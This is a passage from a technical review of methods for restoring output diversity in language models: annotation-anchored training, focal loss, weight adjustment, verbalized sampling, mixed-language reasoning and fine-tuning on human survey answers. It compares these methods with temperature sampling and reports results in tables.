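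The table gives the average entropy of labels for eight features of stories, such as genre and location.

| Model size (weights) | Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Annotation-anchored training | Share of the loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

At the largest size, the two fine-tuned models had nearly the same average score on tests of knowledge and reasoning (62.3 and 62.4 per cent). The main drawback is that developers must annotate the pretraining text and train the model from scratch. Without annotated pretraining, the 1-billion-weight model reached only 7.06. Even the largest model in the trial was small, so the result may not hold for current commercial models.

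*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses a related idea in reinforcement learning. It links different kinds of answer to explicit "mode tokens", so choosing a different token leads the model towards a different kind of answer.

### Changing the loss or the weights

Verine and colleagues recommend changing the training loss where temperature fails. The usual loss for a correct token with probability q is −log q. Some alternatives build on the focal loss:

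loss = −(1 − q)^γ × log q

With γ = 2, the loss on a correct token is multiplied by 0.01 if q = 0.9 and by 0.81 if q = 0.1. Training therefore gives less weight to tokens the model already predicts with confidence and relatively more to rare ones.

However, the focal loss is lowest when the model's probabilities are more even than those in the data. If two answers appear 80 and 20 per cent of the time, the usual loss is lowest at those probabilities, while the focal loss with γ = 2 is lowest at about 63 and 37 per cent. The focal loss may correct a model that would otherwise be too narrow, but it could also add too much variety to a model that would otherwise match the data.

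In *CreativityNeuro*, Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) adjust a model's weights without further training. They run the model on contrasting prompts, such as "Surprise me" and "Be precise", find weights that matter much more for the creative prompts, and multiply those weights by a constant.

They tested this on six models with 3 to 14 billion weights by asking each for ten words as unrelated to one another as possible. On average, a model's ten most frequent words made up 25.5 per cent of its output before the change and 15.3 per cent after. The effect was smaller on longer answers, where the average similarity between a model's replies fell by 2.4 to 5.5 per cent. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, fell by about 3 percentage points. The researchers used the word task to choose the best configuration for each model, so the gain on that task may be somewhat inflated.

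### How the remedies compare with temperature

Five of the trials varied the temperature for comparison.

| Remedy | Temperatures tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized sampling | 0.4 to 1.4 | Better trade-off between diversity and quality in both models tested |
| String Seed of Thought | 0.6 to 1.0 | 6.19 distinct answers out of 8, against 5.57 for the best temperature |
| Mixed reasoning languages | 0.2 to 2.0 | At T = 1.0, about as diverse as English at T = 2.0 |
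| Annotation-anchored training | 0.6 to 1.1 | More diversity at similar quality |
| Weight adjustment | 0.9 to 1.2 | Better scores on the word task than any sampling method tested |

Among the prompt methods, verbalized sampling has the strongest evidence of an advantage over temperature, because Zhang and colleagues measured quality as well as diversity and tested temperatures above 1. Its results improved further at higher temperatures, and it also worked well with top-p and min-p.

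Misaki and Akiba ran their method at T = 0.6 and tested the ordinary prompt only up to T = 1.0, so they didn't test whether a temperature above 1.0, which flattens the model's own probabilities, would have worked as well. At T = 1.0, the ordinary prompt scored slightly higher on the benchmark's measure of usefulness, at 6.03 against 5.92.

Mixing languages can be combined with raising the temperature, since the diversity of mixed-language answers rose further as T increased. Xu and Zhang used only Qwen3-8B in that comparison and reported only diversity. Incoherent answers at T = 2.0 could count as distinct, so English may have produced fewer useful alternatives than its diversity score suggests. The quality of the mixed-language answers at T = 1.0 is also unknown.

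The annotation-trained models produced more diverse outputs than ordinarily fine-tuned models across the temperatures tested. Raising the temperature of the ordinary models lowered quality and eventually stopped adding diversity.

### Fine-tuning on answers from the target population

Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four post-trained models, with up to 4 billion weights, on human answers to three surveys and on human-written programs. Each survey prompt described a demographic group and asked a multiple-choice question. The survey score is the model's collision probability (the chance that two answers match) divided by that of the real respondents, so a score above 1 means the model's answers vary too little. For programs, they measured how similar the code's structure was instead of counting exact matches.

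The table gives the median ratio before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on all the available data.

| Model | General Social Survey (US) | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-2b | 2.11 → 1.00 | 2.42 → 1.00 | 2.05 → 0.99 | 1.04 → 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.99 → 0.99 | 1.04 → 1.02 | 1.10 → 1.01 | 0.74 → 0.92 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.61 → 1.00 | 2.02 → 1.01 | 1.77 → 1.01 | 0.84 → 1.00 |
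| gemma-3-4b | 2.28 → 1.01 | 2.92 → 1.01 | 2.53 → 1.01 | 1.64 → 0.97 |

Fine-tuning made the narrow models more varied and the overly varied ones less so. With more than about 3,000 survey examples, all 12 combinations of model and survey had median ratios within 10 per cent of 1. Training on too few examples could move the ratio further from 1. On the General Social Survey, it raised Qwen3.5-2B's ratio from 0.99 to 2.22.

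The answers also became more accurate, which a matching ratio alone would not guarantee. Before fine-tuning, matching the human answers would have required moving a median of 32 to 76 per cent of the probability, depending on the model and survey. After fine-tuning, the median was 6 to 11 per cent. Changing the temperature could not have corrected the ranking of the answers by probability.

Skobelev and colleagues prove that a close match to the target also limits the error in diversity:

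|model's collision probability − target's collision probability| ≤ √KL

Here KL is the forward KL divergence, with the target in place of the reference model. A divergence of 0.01 allows a gap of at most 0.1. The divergence adds up over the tokens of an answer, so at 0.001 per token, a 400-token answer has a total of 0.4. This raises the limit to 0.63, which is too loose to be useful.

The survey results held up for people whose answers the researchers had not used in training, with median ratios between 1.01 and 1.08. But the same questions appeared in training and testing, so the experiment doesn't show that the models would match human answers to new questions.

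The evidence that models can start out too varied is weaker and comes mainly from the programs. Before fine-tuning, only 43 per cent of Qwen3.5-2B's programs and 14 per cent of Qwen3.5-4B's were valid Python that the researchers could compare. Reasoning was also on by default for the larger model and off for the smaller one.

In the survey, fine-tuning did not always cause collapse. Fine-tuning moves a model towards its training examples, and whether this narrows its outputs depends on which examples are used and how many there are. The Olmo 3 Think models, for example, produced much less varied outputs after fine-tuning on answers from only two teacher models.

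Springer and colleagues found that post-training on more examples reduced diversity, which seems to conflict with the survey results. However, their examples covered a narrower range than the pretraining text, so models that fit them more closely produced less varied output. They confirmed this by fine-tuning models on sets of about 200,000 stories limited to 5, 14 or 48 topics. With ordinary fine-tuning, fewer topics in the data led to fewer topics in the output.

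### Remedies inside a training loop

Prompt methods leave the weights unchanged, so they affect a training loop only if developers use the resulting answers as training data. Zhang and colleagues tested one round of such training. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote 1,000 competition mathematics questions under each prompting method, and Qwen3-32B wrote the solutions. The researchers then trained three smaller Qwen models on these questions and solutions.

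| Training questions | Average accuracy on three mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| No added training | 32.8% |
| One question per request | 30.6% |
| Plain lists | 34.3% |
| Verbalized sampling | 36.1% |
| Verbalized sampling over several turns | 37.5% |

Training on questions from direct requests made the models worse on average, while training on the more varied questions improved them. Requesting questions as a plain list gave about two thirds of the gain that basic verbalized sampling gave over direct requests. The models that wrote the questions were not trained on them, so the trial doesn't show whether the benefit would last when a model repeatedly trains on its own text.

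Reinforcement learning is a more direct test because the model learns from its own answers throughout. *PRISM* (2026) first trains a model to produce different correct solutions in response to a controllable input, then uses that control during reinforcement learning. In mathematics and programming, this method preserved diversity that reinforcement learning lost when it started from an ordinary fine-tuned model.

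Annotation-anchored training and fine-tuning on human answers change the weights, so their benefits can carry over into the text a model writes to train its successor, but neither trial continued into a second generation. Later rounds could still lose rare answers by chance unless they also included human data, and a new round of preference training could narrow the model's range of answers again.
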